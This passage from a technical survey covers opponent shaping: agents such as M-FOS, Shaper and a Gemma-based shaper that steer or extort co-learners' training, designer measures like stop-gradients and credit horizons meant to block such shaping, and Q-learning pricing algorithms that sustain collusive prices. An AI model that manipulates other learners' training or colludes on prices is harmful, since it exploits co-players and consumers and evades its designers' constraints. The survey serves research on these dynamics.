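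Lu and colleagues adjusted the weights with two methods, PPO and a genetic algorithm. PPO is a common policy gradient method, and it treats the co-player's updates as part of the environment. The genetic algorithm makes random changes to the weights and keeps the versions that score best, without computing any gradients.

"Model-free" means that M-FOS has no model of how the co-player learns. In the repeated dilemma it does observe the co-player's policy, which consists of only five probabilities.

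### Exploiting naive learners and LOLA

These experiments use the same additive payoffs as before, so we can calculate how often each player cooperated from the two scores. If the agent scores s1 and the co-player s2, the co-player cooperated in a fraction (2s1 + s2 + 6)/3 of the rounds. Swapping s1 and s2 gives the agent's rate.

| Agent and co-player | Scores | Cooperation rates |
|---|---|---|
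| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30, −1.52 | 55%, 63% |
| M-FOS (PPO) and naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | 40%, 95% |
| M-FOS (genetic) and naive learner | −0.745, −1.69 | 63%, 94% |
| M-FOS (PPO) and LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | 98%, 97% |
| M-FOS (genetic) and LOLA | −0.73, −2.09 | 36%, 82% |
| Two M-FOS agents (PPO) | −1.01 each | 99% each |

M-FOS did far better than LOLA against a naive learner, even though LOLA had the learner's exact update rule. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because LOLA looks only one learning step ahead.

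The naive learner's −2.14 is worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. In the run that Lu and colleagues plotted, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then kept switching between an extortionate policy and defection. This works because the learner is always adapting to the policy it has just faced, and M-FOS then switches to the other. In the small repeated game, agent 2's slope in q is 2t − 1, which is +1 when agent 1 reciprocates fully and −1 when it never does. If agent 1 alternates evenly between the two, agent 2's cooperation stays about where it is. With q close to 1, agent 1 then averages −0.5 and agent 2 averages −2, close to the measured scores.

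Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against a co-player without this lag. The co-player was given M-FOS's next policy in advance and took a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, with a policy close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategy. A player with an extortion factor of 3 earns the same score against a co-player that always cooperates.

The result against LOLA is less robust. For each pairing, Lu and colleagues' main results come from whichever of the two optimisers did better, and M-FOS exploited LOLA only when trained with the genetic algorithm. When M-FOS was trained with PPO, it and LOLA cooperated almost all the time.

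In the Coin Game, M-FOS no longer had access to the co-player's policy. Its meta-policy took the games from the last episode as input and passed a vector to a second network, which chose the moves. Two PPO learners scored 4.25 each, and two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each. When M-FOS played a PPO learner, M-FOS scored 44.26 and the learner −24.62, for a combined score less than half that of two M-FOS agents. The learner picked up more and more coins of its own colour over the meta-episode, so M-FOS had steered it towards cooperation and taken the gains.

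How M-FOS agents use this influence depends on their reward. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, M-FOS agents rewarded for both players' average score led every co-player tested into full mutual cooperation, while those with selfish rewards exploited weaker learners.

### Independent learning one level up

When two M-FOS agents meet, each can influence the policies that the other chooses from episode to episode. Neither accounts for how the other's meta-policy learns, because the meta-policy's weights change only after the meta-episode, too late to affect either agent's return from it. Each agent therefore treats the other's meta-policy as part of the environment, so the two are independent learners in the meta-game.

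This avoids the regress of agents predicting each other's predictions, but it brings back the problem of many equilibria. If both meta-policies choose constant defection in every episode, neither agent gains by changing alone. Lu and colleagues describe independent learning in this setting as unstable and highly dependent on the starting point.

They dealt with this by training the agents against only naive learners at first, then lowering the share of naive learners to zero slowly enough for the agents to keep playing nearly optimally against the current mix. By the time M-FOS agents mostly met each other, they had already learned to reward cooperation, because doing so had increased their own returns against naive learners. The final policies were mostly close to tit-for-tat.

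### One network with a longer memory

M-FOS uses one policy to choose another, which becomes awkward when the policies are large networks. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) replaces both policies with a single recurrent network, called Shaper, that chooses moves directly. Shaper's memory carries over between episodes and resets only at the end of the meta-episode.

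Khan and colleagues divide what this memory holds into history and context. History is what has happened so far in the current episode, which an agent needs in order to reciprocate. Context is what happened in earlier episodes, which shows how the co-player has been learning. M-FOS splits the two between its two policies, while Shaper keeps both in a single policy.

Shaper learns through evolution strategies, which add random noise to its weights and move them towards the versions that earned more reward. The table shows average scores against naive learners, with the named agent's score first. The Good Shepherd is an earlier method that plays one fixed policy throughout the meta-episode and remembers at most one round.

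| Agent | Repeated dilemma (per round) | Dilemma on a grid (per episode) |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 22.4, 21.5 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 15.5, 23.9 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 16.2, 24.4 |
| Naive learner | −2.0, −2.0 | 5.6, 5.6 |

The Good Shepherd's result in the repeated dilemma is the best evidence here that cooperation comes from a longer credit horizon. Its shaping agent, like the naive learners, could respond only to the previous round. The main difference was that the shaping agent's return covered many of the co-player's updates, and this was enough to replace mutual defection with a high level of cooperation. The comparison is imperfect because the shaping agent and the naive learners also used different optimisers.

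In the grid game, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they meet, and each player's mix of coins sets its chance of cooperating. All three shaping methods left both players better off than two naive learners. Shaper used more than reciprocity to do this. Early in the meta-episode, it picked up almost all the coins, especially the "defect" ones, so the learner had mostly "cooperate" coins to practise with. M-FOS scored only 7.4 in this game when Khan and colleagues trained it with PPO instead of evolution strategies, so a long credit horizon does not guarantee good results with every optimiser.

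Keeping memory between episodes, called context, helps Shaper but is not always necessary. When the co-player stopped learning after two episodes, Shaper scored −0.8 with context and −1.25 without it, because context let it switch from shaping the co-player to exploiting it. But in matching pennies with 100 rounds per episode, erasing the memory between episodes made no difference, because a single episode gave Shaper enough information about the co-player. Designers therefore cannot rely on clearing an agent's memory between episodes to prevent shaping.

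Khan and colleagues also question the Coin Game as a test. The board doesn't record who took which coin, but the players' positions often reveal this, and the memoryless Good Shepherd did about as well there as Shaper. They also found that an experienced agent could take every coin before a beginner reached any, which left the beginner unable to learn. Part of M-FOS's large advantage over the PPO learner may therefore have come from facing a beginner.

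### How much experience shaping takes

Learning over whole meta-episodes requires a lot of data, because each one provides only one sample of how the co-player learns. Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, studied a simplified M-FOS that rounds every policy to a point on a grid and keeps a table of how good each choice is. They proved an upper bound on the number of samples this version needs to get close to optimal shaping, apart from a constant error caused by the rounding. The bound grows exponentially with the number of situations, actions and agents in the underlying game.

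The growth comes from the number of possible policies. A policy for the repeated dilemma has five probabilities, one for each situation a player can face. If each probability can take 11 values, there are 11⁵, or about 161,000, policies for one player and about 26 billion pairs of policies. Each additional situation multiplies the number of pairs by 121.

In experiments with matching pennies, the number of samples needed did grow exponentially. The theorem covers only the shaping of a naive learner, and its upper bound does not prove that other methods need as many samples. Shaper, for example, does not list policies.

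### Why the batch matters

The method by Meulemans and colleagues introduced earlier, known as COALA-PG, credits each move with later reward from all the games played in parallel. With B such games, it multiplies the slope of each move's log-probability by

(1/B) × (the rest of the reward from the same game in this episode + the reward from all B games in later episodes).

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true slope on average. The M-FOS rule leaves out the factor 1/B for the current episode, which gives immediate reward B times the correct weight. A rule that ignores batching counts only later reward from the same game.

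Suppose an agent plays 16 games in parallel. A cooperative move in one game lowers the agent's reward by 1 now, but it also changes the co-player's update, which raises the agent's later reward by 0.2 in every game. The move is worth making because the later gains total 3.2, but only COALA-PG gives it positive credit.

| Rule | Credit for the move |
|---|---|
| COALA-PG | (−1 + 16 × 0.2)/16 = +0.14 |
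| M-FOS | −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 |
| Batching ignored | (−1 + 0.2)/16 = −0.05 |

The two faulty rules differ only by a factor of 16, so they push the agent in the same direction. They performed identically in Meulemans and colleagues' experiments with the repeated dilemma. Despite the error, M-FOS worked in the original dilemma experiments because Lu and colleagues calculated the returns exactly instead of sampling games.

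### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues explain in three steps why agents that learn to exploit naive learners should cooperate with each other. They tested these steps in a repeated dilemma with the same payoffs as the one used here. They call an agent learning-aware if its return is measured over a period that includes the co-player's learning updates.

First, a learning-aware agent trained only against naive learners learned to extort them, even when it began by always defecting. Press and Dyson's extortion formula closely fitted the learned policies but not random ones.

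When two such agents train together, they go from extorting to cooperating. Neither changes its weights during the meta-episode, so neither can steer the other's updates, and each can only adapt to the policy it faces. The best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate more, so although two extortioners score badly when they first meet, their gradients point towards cooperation.

This works reliably only when the group includes both naive learners and learning-aware agents. Learning-aware agents learned to cooperate in a mixed group, but among themselves they could not escape mutual defection, because none of them could observe a co-player learning. Mutual defection is not an equilibrium in the mixed group, since an agent gains by sometimes rewarding a naive learner for cooperating. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium either, because a slightly different policy shapes naive learners faster, but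 the policies that replaced it still cooperated fully with each other.

This also explains M-FOS's training schedule, which provided the naive learners first and the other M-FOS agents later.

LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts with the actual co-player's weights. If LOLA looks only a few steps ahead, the simulated learner still resembles the co-player, which is itself an extortioner. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated in this case. With 20 steps, the simulated learner moved too far from the co-player, and the LOLA agents tried to extort each other and both scored poorly. Adding the ordinary gradient against the real co-player improved their results.

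In these small games, Meulemans and colleagues calculated the effect of the co-player's learning by differentiating through it. The experiments therefore support the account of why cooperation emerges, but they do not show that it can emerge without those derivatives. To test this, the researchers trained recurrent networks with COALA-PG on sampled games. Each meta-episode had 20 episodes of ten rounds, with 16 games in parallel, and three quarters of the co-players were naive learners. The agents did not know which kind of co-player they faced.

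The COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners, encouraging them to cooperate early in the meta-episode and exploiting them towards the end. With the M-FOS rule, the whole group defected. COALA-PG agents also failed to cooperate in groups without naive learners. Weis and colleagues later replaced the naive learners with agents that adapt within an episode.

The second test was CleanUp-lite, a game in which two players harvest apples that grow more slowly as a nearby river becomes dirtier. Each player would rather leave the cleaning to the other, and can "zap" the other to freeze it for five steps. COALA-PG agents that trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with the other model-free rules. They also zapped each other less and earned more. COALA-PG agents that trained only against naive learners left more of the cleaning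 to those learners, but the learners still earned more than with agents trained by the other rules.

### Steering a language model's training

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the approach to language models. Both players were copies of a Gemma 2 model with about 2 billion weights, and each had its own small set of trainable weights. Each round, a player produced a single letter as its move. The naive learner updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes, to increase its total reward over all of them. The shaper's prompt contained the last round's moves and a count of all the outcomes so far.

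In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. They also tested a version in which the shaper gets 6 for mutual cooperation, and a stag hunt, where both players do best by hunting a stag together but can hunt hares safely alone.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper and naive learner |
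|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |

In the ordinary dilemma, these scores mean that the learner cooperated in more than 99% of rounds and the shaper in about 3%. No extortionate policy could score this high against a co-player that had found its best reply, since that co-player would defect. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held steady for a while and slowly cut back further. By the end, the learner may have tried defection too rarely to discover that it scored higher. The shaper did about as well against learners that began by cooperating 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

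Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a running count of outcomes to check whether the extra information alone explained this. The two learners still ended in mutual defection. But they reset the count after each episode, so the learner that received it had both less information and a shorter credit horizon than the shaper, and the test cannot fully separate the effects of these two differences.

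The experiments show that one language model can steer another's training through play alone, and that the result depends on what the shaper is rewarded for. They do not show that two shapers would learn to reciprocate, because every shaper played a naive learner. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tuned the shaper's settings for each game and opponent, but kept the naive learners' settings mostly the same.

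### Where the credit has to stop

In the earlier example of a fixed policy over N episodes, agent 1's slope in reciprocity depends on whether its return ends before agent 2's next update. At q = t = 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.1 for agent 2, the slope is +11 if the return covers eleven episodes and −0.5 if it ends after one. A stop-gradient on agent 2 doesn't change the eleven-episode slope when agent 1 estimates it from sampled rewards.

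Whether an agent gets credit for influencing its co-player's learning depends largely on how the training code handles the end of an episode. Meulemans and colleagues' code ignores the end-of-episode signal, so the return continues through the co-player's updates. Stopping the return at that signal removes this credit, but the designer also has to check any learned estimate of future reward, because an estimate that includes later episodes would restore it. Selecting whole training runs by their results could also restore it.

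The return should stop at the end of an episode only if the co-player does not update before then. If the co-player updates after every ten rounds of a 100-round episode, the return from one episode already covers nine updates.

Discounting later episodes weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. With two episodes, giving the second a weight of 0.1 raises the learning rate needed for reciprocity from 1/3 to about 1.8, but adding more episodes lowers the required rate again.

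LOLA needs no reward from later episodes, so shortening the credit horizon does not stop it. To rule out both kinds of shaping, a designer has to shorten the horizon and also prevent the agent from differentiating through its co-player's learning update.

Both restrictions have to apply during training, because agents can continue shaping after their own training has ended. The clearest example is DUOS, which Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. DUOS trains a network to update the agent's policy, rather than training the policy directly. After each match, the network takes the agent's own play as input and outputs changes to its policy. Training adds random noise to these changes and reinforces the ones that lead to higher value over the rest of a 100-match lifetime. The network is then frozen and used to train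 new policies from random starting points. Its behaviour is consistent with shaping, even though it never has access to the co-player's weights, policy or rewards.

DUOS had the highest average score in Lee and colleagues' tournaments and the highest self-play score. But the self-play score is weak evidence that selfish agents learn to reciprocate, because when DUOS trained against itself, Lee and colleagues credited both agents with their average value, which rewards cooperation directly.

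Ending the return before the co-player's update still leaves the agent credit for the co-player's reactions within the episode.

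## Independent learners that learn reciprocity anyway

In the experiments described so far, agents that treat their co-players as fixed have mostly ended up defecting. But holding a co-player fixed during an update does not rule out cooperation, and the outcome depends on how the agents start and whom they train with. In one recent experiment, ordinary independent learners came to cooperate with each other when half of their partners played random policies.

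### The same equilibria with or without a stop-gradient

An independent learner follows the gradient of its return with the co-player's policy held fixed, so it has no incentive to leave a Nash equilibrium, whether that is mutual tit-for-tat or mutual defection. A stop-gradient doesn't change any payoffs, so it can't add or remove equilibria, but it can affect which one training reaches.

The small repeated game can show this if both agents reciprocate. Let each cooperate with probability c + t × (the co-player's last move), and let s1 and s2 be the fractions of rounds in which they cooperate over a long game. Since s2 is c2 + t2s1, agent 1's average payoff is

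J1 = (2t2 − 1)s1 + 2c2 − 2.

With agent 2 held fixed, agent 1 gains by cooperating more, through a higher c1 or t1, whenever t2 exceeds one half. The slope in c1 is (2t2 − 1)/(1 − t1t2), and the slope in t1 is s2 times that. If both agents start with the same policy and take equal small steps, they end up as follows.

| | Start with t = 0.7 | Start with t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation c at the start | 0.2 | 0.2 |
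| Final c | 0.25 | 0 |
| Final t | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Final cooperation rate | 100% | 0% |
| Final payoff per round | −1 | −2 |

The agents in the left column learn to cooperate after every cooperative move and after a quarter of defections. The agents in both columns are independent learners, and the two groups differ only in how strongly they reciprocated at the start.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, found a parallel result for a program whose forecasts influence the event it forecasts. Let p be the forecast probability and f(p) the true probability after the program announces p. The program's score is highest when the forecast matches the true probability. With a stop-gradient on f(p), the program has an incentive to change its forecast unless it is at a fixed point, where f(p) = p and the forecast is accurate.

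Suppose the penalty is the squared error and f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. With the stop-gradient, the forecast settles at 0.4, where the expected penalty is 0.24. Without the stop-gradient, the program does better by forecasting 0. The event then happens with probability 0.2, so the forecast is wrong, but the expected penalty falls to 0.2 because the event has become easier to predict.

There may be several fixed points. If a forecast above 50% makes a bank run 90% likely and a lower forecast makes it 10% likely, then forecasts of 10% and 90% are both accurate. A program that starts at 30% settles at 10%, and one that starts at 60% settles at 90%. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that the starting point and the details of training determine which fixed point the program reaches. Mutual tit-for-tat and mutual defection are self-consistent in the same way.

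They also warn that other kinds of training can bypass the stop-gradient. A program that tries out forecasts and records the scores would learn how its forecasts affect the event, and so would a search over training methods that keeps the one with the highest total score. Reinforcement learners discover a co-player's reactions by the same trial and error.

### Learners that do not know whom they face

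In February 2026, Weis and colleagues trained independent learners on a 100-round dilemma. They added 2 to each of the payoffs used here, so mutual cooperation pays 1 per round and mutual defection pays 0. Each learner was a recurrent network that saw the whole history of the current game. It played half its games against another learner and half against a random policy that remembered one round, with all five cooperation probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The learner was not told which kind of co-player it faced.

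Weis and colleagues tested two learning methods. Advantage actor-critic is a standard policy gradient method that also learns to estimate future reward. Their own method, predictive policy improvement, trains a model to predict everything that happens in a game, including the agent's own moves. They first train this model on 200,000 games between random policies. During play, the agent uses the model to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choices towards moves that lead to more reward. They then add the new games to the training data and repeat the cycle 30 times.

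Over ten runs, both kinds of learner converged to cooperation. The researchers then removed one ingredient at a time.

| Co-players in training | Does the learner know whom it faces? | Result between learners |
|---|---|---|
| Learners and random policies | No | Cooperation |
| Learners and random policies | Yes | Mutual defection |
| Learners only | Always a learner | Mutual defection |

In the middle condition, the learner received a random co-player's five probabilities at the start of the game, or a row of zeros if the co-player was another learner. Varied partners were not enough to produce cooperation in this condition. The learner can use this information to choose the right reply to each random policy and develop a separate way of playing against other learners. Without it, a learner has to infer its co-player's policy from the moves, and the same network then does this with other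 learners too.

A learner benefits from working out how its co-player responds because some random policies reward cooperation. Suppose a random policy responded only to the learner's last move. Cooperating would be the better choice if the policy's probability of cooperating were more than 0.5 higher after cooperation than after defection, which is true of one random policy in eight. Constant defection is the best reply to the rest, but a learner that never tests its co-player misses the gain from cooperating when it meets a policy that rewards it.

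In theory, the fixed length of 100 rounds should rule out cooperation, because perfect players would reason backwards from the last round. Weis and colleagues argue that networks as small as theirs behave much as they would in an endless game. A more capable learner might discover which round is last and start defecting there, then in earlier rounds.

They also proved a fixed-point result for their predictive agents. The model determines the policy, the policy produces the games, and the games train the next model. Each update treats the games as given, which amounts to a stop-gradient on the agent's influence over its own data. Under standard continuity assumptions, there is always at least one point where small updates would not improve the model's predictions. The theorem does not determine whether agents cooperate at such a point, which in the experiments depended on the choice of training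 partners.

### From adaptation to mutual extortion

To find out why the learners cooperated, Weis and colleagues built up the result in stages, using their predictive agents. They based the stages on Meulemans and colleagues' account of how extortion leads to cooperation, but replaced the naive learner with one that adapts within the game.

An agent trained only against random policies moved to the best reply within a single game when tested against particular fixed strategies.

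They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. An agent that reliably finds the best reply is vulnerable to extortion because a co-player that controls which reply is best can steer it.

Finally, two extortioners trained against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and the weight updates then reinforced the more cooperative play. In the full experiment, the random policies keep adaptation useful, so the learners remain susceptible to this pressure. Partway through that training, learners tried to extort each other in the early rounds and cooperated more later in the game. Their cooperation was conditional, since they mostly defected once they had identified a random policy that did not respond like tit-for-tat.

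The same stages were less reliable with actor-critic agents. The new agent earned about 1.25 per round against its frozen victim, compared with about 0.9 for the predictive agent, but its play was irregular and looked more like a strategy specific to that opponent than ordinary extortion. When two of these agents trained together, they moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they later collapsed into mutual defection.

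Actor-critic agents cooperated in the full experiment, and the random partners may have stabilised them. But Weis and colleagues also searched for the best training settings separately at each stage, and the bonus for random behaviour was ten times as large in the full experiment as in the unstable stage, so it is unclear how much of the stability came from the partners. Because of this search, the results show what standard policy gradients can do with good settings but don't show how often they would do it by default.

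Neither method differentiates through a co-player, so a stop-gradient would not have prevented this cooperation.

### Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma

Q-learning is an older form of independent learning. The agent keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward for each action in each situation. After each move, it adjusts the Q-value of the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action. It usually plays the action with the highest Q-value but, with a small probability ε, explores by trying another. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, considered Q-learning well suited to repeated games against an unknown opponent because it needs no model of its environment and learns during play. Later studies disagreed about whether Q-learners cooperate with each other.

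Q-learners can cooperate even without a memory. In *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010) analysed learners that take infinitely small steps and do not see earlier moves. In their prisoner's dilemma, a policy gradient method settled on defection. From some starting values, the Q-learners never settled, but they cooperated most of the time. A Q-learner updates its estimate for the action it prefers far more often than its estimate for the other, so cooperation can keep a high estimated value long after it stops being the better choice. The pair passes through cooperation, conflict and one-sided exploitation, and often returns to cooperation. This raises both players' average reward above that of mutual defection, but the cooperation cannot be reciprocity, because neither player can see what the other did.

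In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) gave the learners a memory of one round and had both players use the same Q-table. Three symmetric policies are then stable under Q-learning: constant defection, grim trigger and Pavlov. A Pavlov player cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

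Tit-for-tat is not stable, because a stable table has to prescribe the best action even after a defection. With the payoffs used here, forgiving a defection earns more than retaliating whenever γ exceeds one half. If γ is below one half, defecting first earns more than continuing to cooperate.

Bertrand and colleagues proved that learners that start by always defecting can end up playing Pavlov. Without exploration, they reach Pavlov in three steps.

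1. Both players defect, and the estimated value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards its true level. If the starting estimate for cooperating there was higher than that level, both players eventually switch to cooperation.
2. They now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. This lowers the estimated value of defecting after mutual cooperation.
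3. Once that estimate falls below the one for cooperating, they keep cooperating.

The shared table matters because both players switch in the same round, so neither experiences cooperating alone. Bertrand and colleagues name the shared table as the main limitation of their proof. They cite simulations in which learners with separate tables still cooperated most of the time, though they kept switching strategies.

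The payoffs matter too. Pavlov punishes a defection with a single round of mutual defection, so it is stable only if γ exceeds

(gain from defecting on a cooperator)/(loss from one round of mutual defection).

For both payoff tables used so far, this ratio is 1, so no γ below 1 is high enough. Bertrand and colleagues used a dilemma with a stronger incentive to cooperate and set γ to 0.6.

Pavlov is also a weak form of reciprocity. Against a constant defector, it cooperates in every other round and averages −2.5, worse than the −2 it would get by always defecting.

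### Do pricing algorithms punish each other?

Economists have studied the same question with algorithms that set prices. Two sellers face a dilemma because both earn more if both charge high prices, but each gains by undercutting the other. In the most influential experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, two Q-learners repeatedly chose among 15 prices, and each could see both prices from the previous period. They learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one seller to undercut for one period, the other cut its price as well, and then both returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable, which would be a form of reciprocity.

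The main objection is that the algorithms may have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) attributes this view to Abada and Lambin, who blame imperfect exploration. High prices that arise this way are called spurious collusion, as opposed to genuine collusion, which depends on reward and punishment. Several results support the objection. Learners with no memory, which cannot punish anyone, can also end up with high prices. Asker and colleagues found that short-sighted algorithms priced competitively if each update covered all the prices they could have charged, not just the one they chose.

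Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that their algorithms' collusion was genuine. They cited as evidence the algorithms' response to undercutting and the way prices depended on how much weight the algorithms gave to future profit, as expected if the threat of punishment keeps prices high. They classed high prices that result from overly optimistic starting values as spurious. Bertrand and colleagues' result falls between the two categories. Optimistic starting values lead the players to Pavlov, but neither player can then gain by deviating, because the other would punish the deviation.

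The dispute continued in 2025 and 2026. *Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learners with memory can become locked into high prices, but calls this spurious collusion. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) instead treats the learned policies as an implicit code of punishments and proposes to detect and dismantle it.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran the most detailed test so far in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market, then switched learning off and examined the finished policies. Their collusion index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

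| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| One seller undercuts for one period | The other's price falls in 1,013 pairs |
| One seller raises its price for one period | The other's price falls in 960 pairs |
| One seller undercuts once, then resumes its old policy | It loses money in 92% of pairs |
| One seller switches to the best possible reply | Its profit rises by 17.5% on average |
| The opponent cooperates until undercut, then punishes for good | 77% of agents undercut it within four periods |
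| Agents from different training runs meet | The collusion index falls from 0.67 to 0.13 |

The return to high prices was also weak evidence of punishment. In nine pairs out of ten, every combination of starting prices led back to the same prices or cycle of prices, so the pair would recover from any disturbance. Pairs with random tables returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishment rules by hand that worked as intended, so the tables could have held a real one.

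These findings are stronger evidence against reciprocity than against cooperation. A reciprocator responds differently to cooperation and defection, but most of these agents responded to both with a price cut. Their reactions did deter the simplest kind of undercutting by making it unprofitable. But in all but one of the pairs, at least one seller could have gained by changing its policy, so those pairs were not in equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices last because the algorithms stop exploring before they find a better policy.

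The gain from the best reply was smaller, 10.4%, in five pairs that trained until their policies stopped changing, as in the original experiment. The study covers only tabular Q-learning in one market, so it does not show whether neural networks learn real punishment. The sequence models in the experiment by Weis and colleagues are better evidence of learned reciprocity because they distinguished between co-players by how the co-players responded.

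### Reciprocity that wears away

Hutter's study of agents that can predict each other's moves is the main evidence that independent learners lose reciprocity even when they start with it. These learners drifted towards unconditional cooperation because they stopped basing their moves on predictions. This reduced the reward for being predictably cooperative, so cooperation after predicted cooperation declined too. LOLA agents that started the same way kept relying on their predictions, because the shaping term includes the loss from encouraging the co-player to defect.

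The small repeated game suggests why this happens there, although the pair that started with t = 0.7 kept its reciprocity. That pair stopped defecting entirely, so it had nothing left to forgive. Suppose instead that each agent always has a small chance of defecting by mistake. While t is above one half, each agent gains by cooperating more, which it can now do only by forgiving more defections. This lowers t until it reaches one half, where the co-player no longer gains or loses by cooperating. If one agent's t then slips slightly lower, the other begins to defect more, and both slide into mutual defection.

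Hutter's agents had only each other as partners. The study shows that reciprocity between two naive learners can be fragile, but it does not test whether varied partners would preserve it.

Another way to preserve reciprocity is to reward it directly. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) describes agents called Reciprocators, which learn by an ordinary policy gradient method but receive an extra reward. Each Reciprocator keeps a running balance of how much the co-player's moves have helped it, minus how much its own moves have helped the co-player. The extra reward for a move is this balance multiplied by how much the move helps the co-player.

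In a two-round dilemma where both players choose at random in the first round, this makes cooperating in the second round worth on average 1 point more than defecting if the co-player cooperated in the first, and 3 points less if the co-player defected. These averages are the same as under Advantage Alignment with β = 1. Zhou and colleagues report that Reciprocators led naive learners to cooperate. Reciprocators are not strictly independent learners, because they do not maximise only their own return from the game, but their training does not differentiate through the co-player.

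### Conditions that favour reciprocity

The only strict requirement for learning reciprocity is that the agent can remember its co-player's moves or, like Hutter's, predict them. Without either ability, an agent can't reciprocate, but it can still cooperate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe a study by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which pricing algorithms that could see only their own last price kept prices high with unfamiliar partners, while algorithms that could also see the rival's price did not.

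Varied partners help because an agent that always faces the same partner can rely on habits that work only with that partner. The pricing algorithms did this, and their coordination mostly disappeared when they were paired with agents from other runs. The language models that Piche and colleagues trained with ordinary reinforcement learning also played only against current copies of themselves, and they became greedy. It is unknown how much variety is needed, since Weis and colleagues tested only two settings, one where half the partners were random and one where none were.

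In that experiment, hiding partners' identities matters as much as varying the partners. A designer could therefore discourage reciprocity by telling agents whom they face, without changing the gradients. The evidence comes from one game, and agents have to be told throughout training so that they never need to infer their partner's policy.

When learners can reach several equilibria, the starting policy decides which one they reach. In the small game, the dividing line was t = 1/2. For Q-learners, the starting values also matter. When Bertrand and colleagues broke any one of their conditions on those values, the players did not reach Pavlov. These conditions are not entirely artificial, since a neural network first trained against a random opponent became a constant defector and then reached Pavlov after about 6,000 steps of self-play.

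Exploration generally makes cooperation between Q-learners less likely. Bertrand and colleagues found that cooperation was likely when the exploration rate ε was small and never emerged when ε was 0.2. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites evidence that enough exploration eliminates collusion in pricing, and *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes a theoretical limit on how much exploration collusion can survive. Spreading the same amount of exploration over more situations also weakens coordination. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of prices from 15 to 200 without training for longer, the collusion index fell from 0.64 to 0.23.

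Randomness in an agent's partners can have the opposite effect from randomness in the agent's own moves, as it did with the random policies in the experiment by Weis and colleagues.

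## What a stop-gradient cuts between copies that share weights, and what it leaves

In ordinary self-play, two copies of one network train as independent learners. A stop-gradient between them usually has no effect, because the update already contains no derivative of the other copy's behaviour. Whether the copies learn to cooperate then depends on which rewards training credits to each move, and on whether anything outside the gradient favours cooperative policies.

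### How self-play credits each move

When language models train by self-play, one network usually plays every seat, with its current seat given in the prompt. In SPIRAL, the system by Liu and colleagues, the network writes a response for one player, the game program extracts a move from it, and the same network then responds for the other player. Each player is rewarded only at the end of the game, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The update credits each player's result only to that player's responses.

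The trainer subtracts a baseline from each result before crediting it. The baseline is a running average of past results for that game and player, and it corrects for advantages such as moving first. Liu and colleagues found that without it, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing. The baseline does not affect cooperation, because subtracting the same number from the results of cooperating and defecting leaves the difference between them unchanged.

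Several later systems assign credit to moves in a similar way. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) also uses one policy for both players and a separate baseline for each role. *MARSHAL* (2025) adds rewards for individual turns and compares them only with rewards for the same role in other games. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) extends self-play to group conversations, in which the network produces a separate response for each participant. In its zero-sum games, the winner's responses can get a high reward while everyone else's get zero.

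None of these rules includes the shared-weight term, so adding a stop-gradient to the copy's move probabilities would change nothing. Each player receives the other's moves as text, and automatic differentiation does not pass through sampled words. Pairing each response with its own player's result already has the effect of a stop-gradient. Implementations often do this with a mask that leaves the other player's words out of the calculation.

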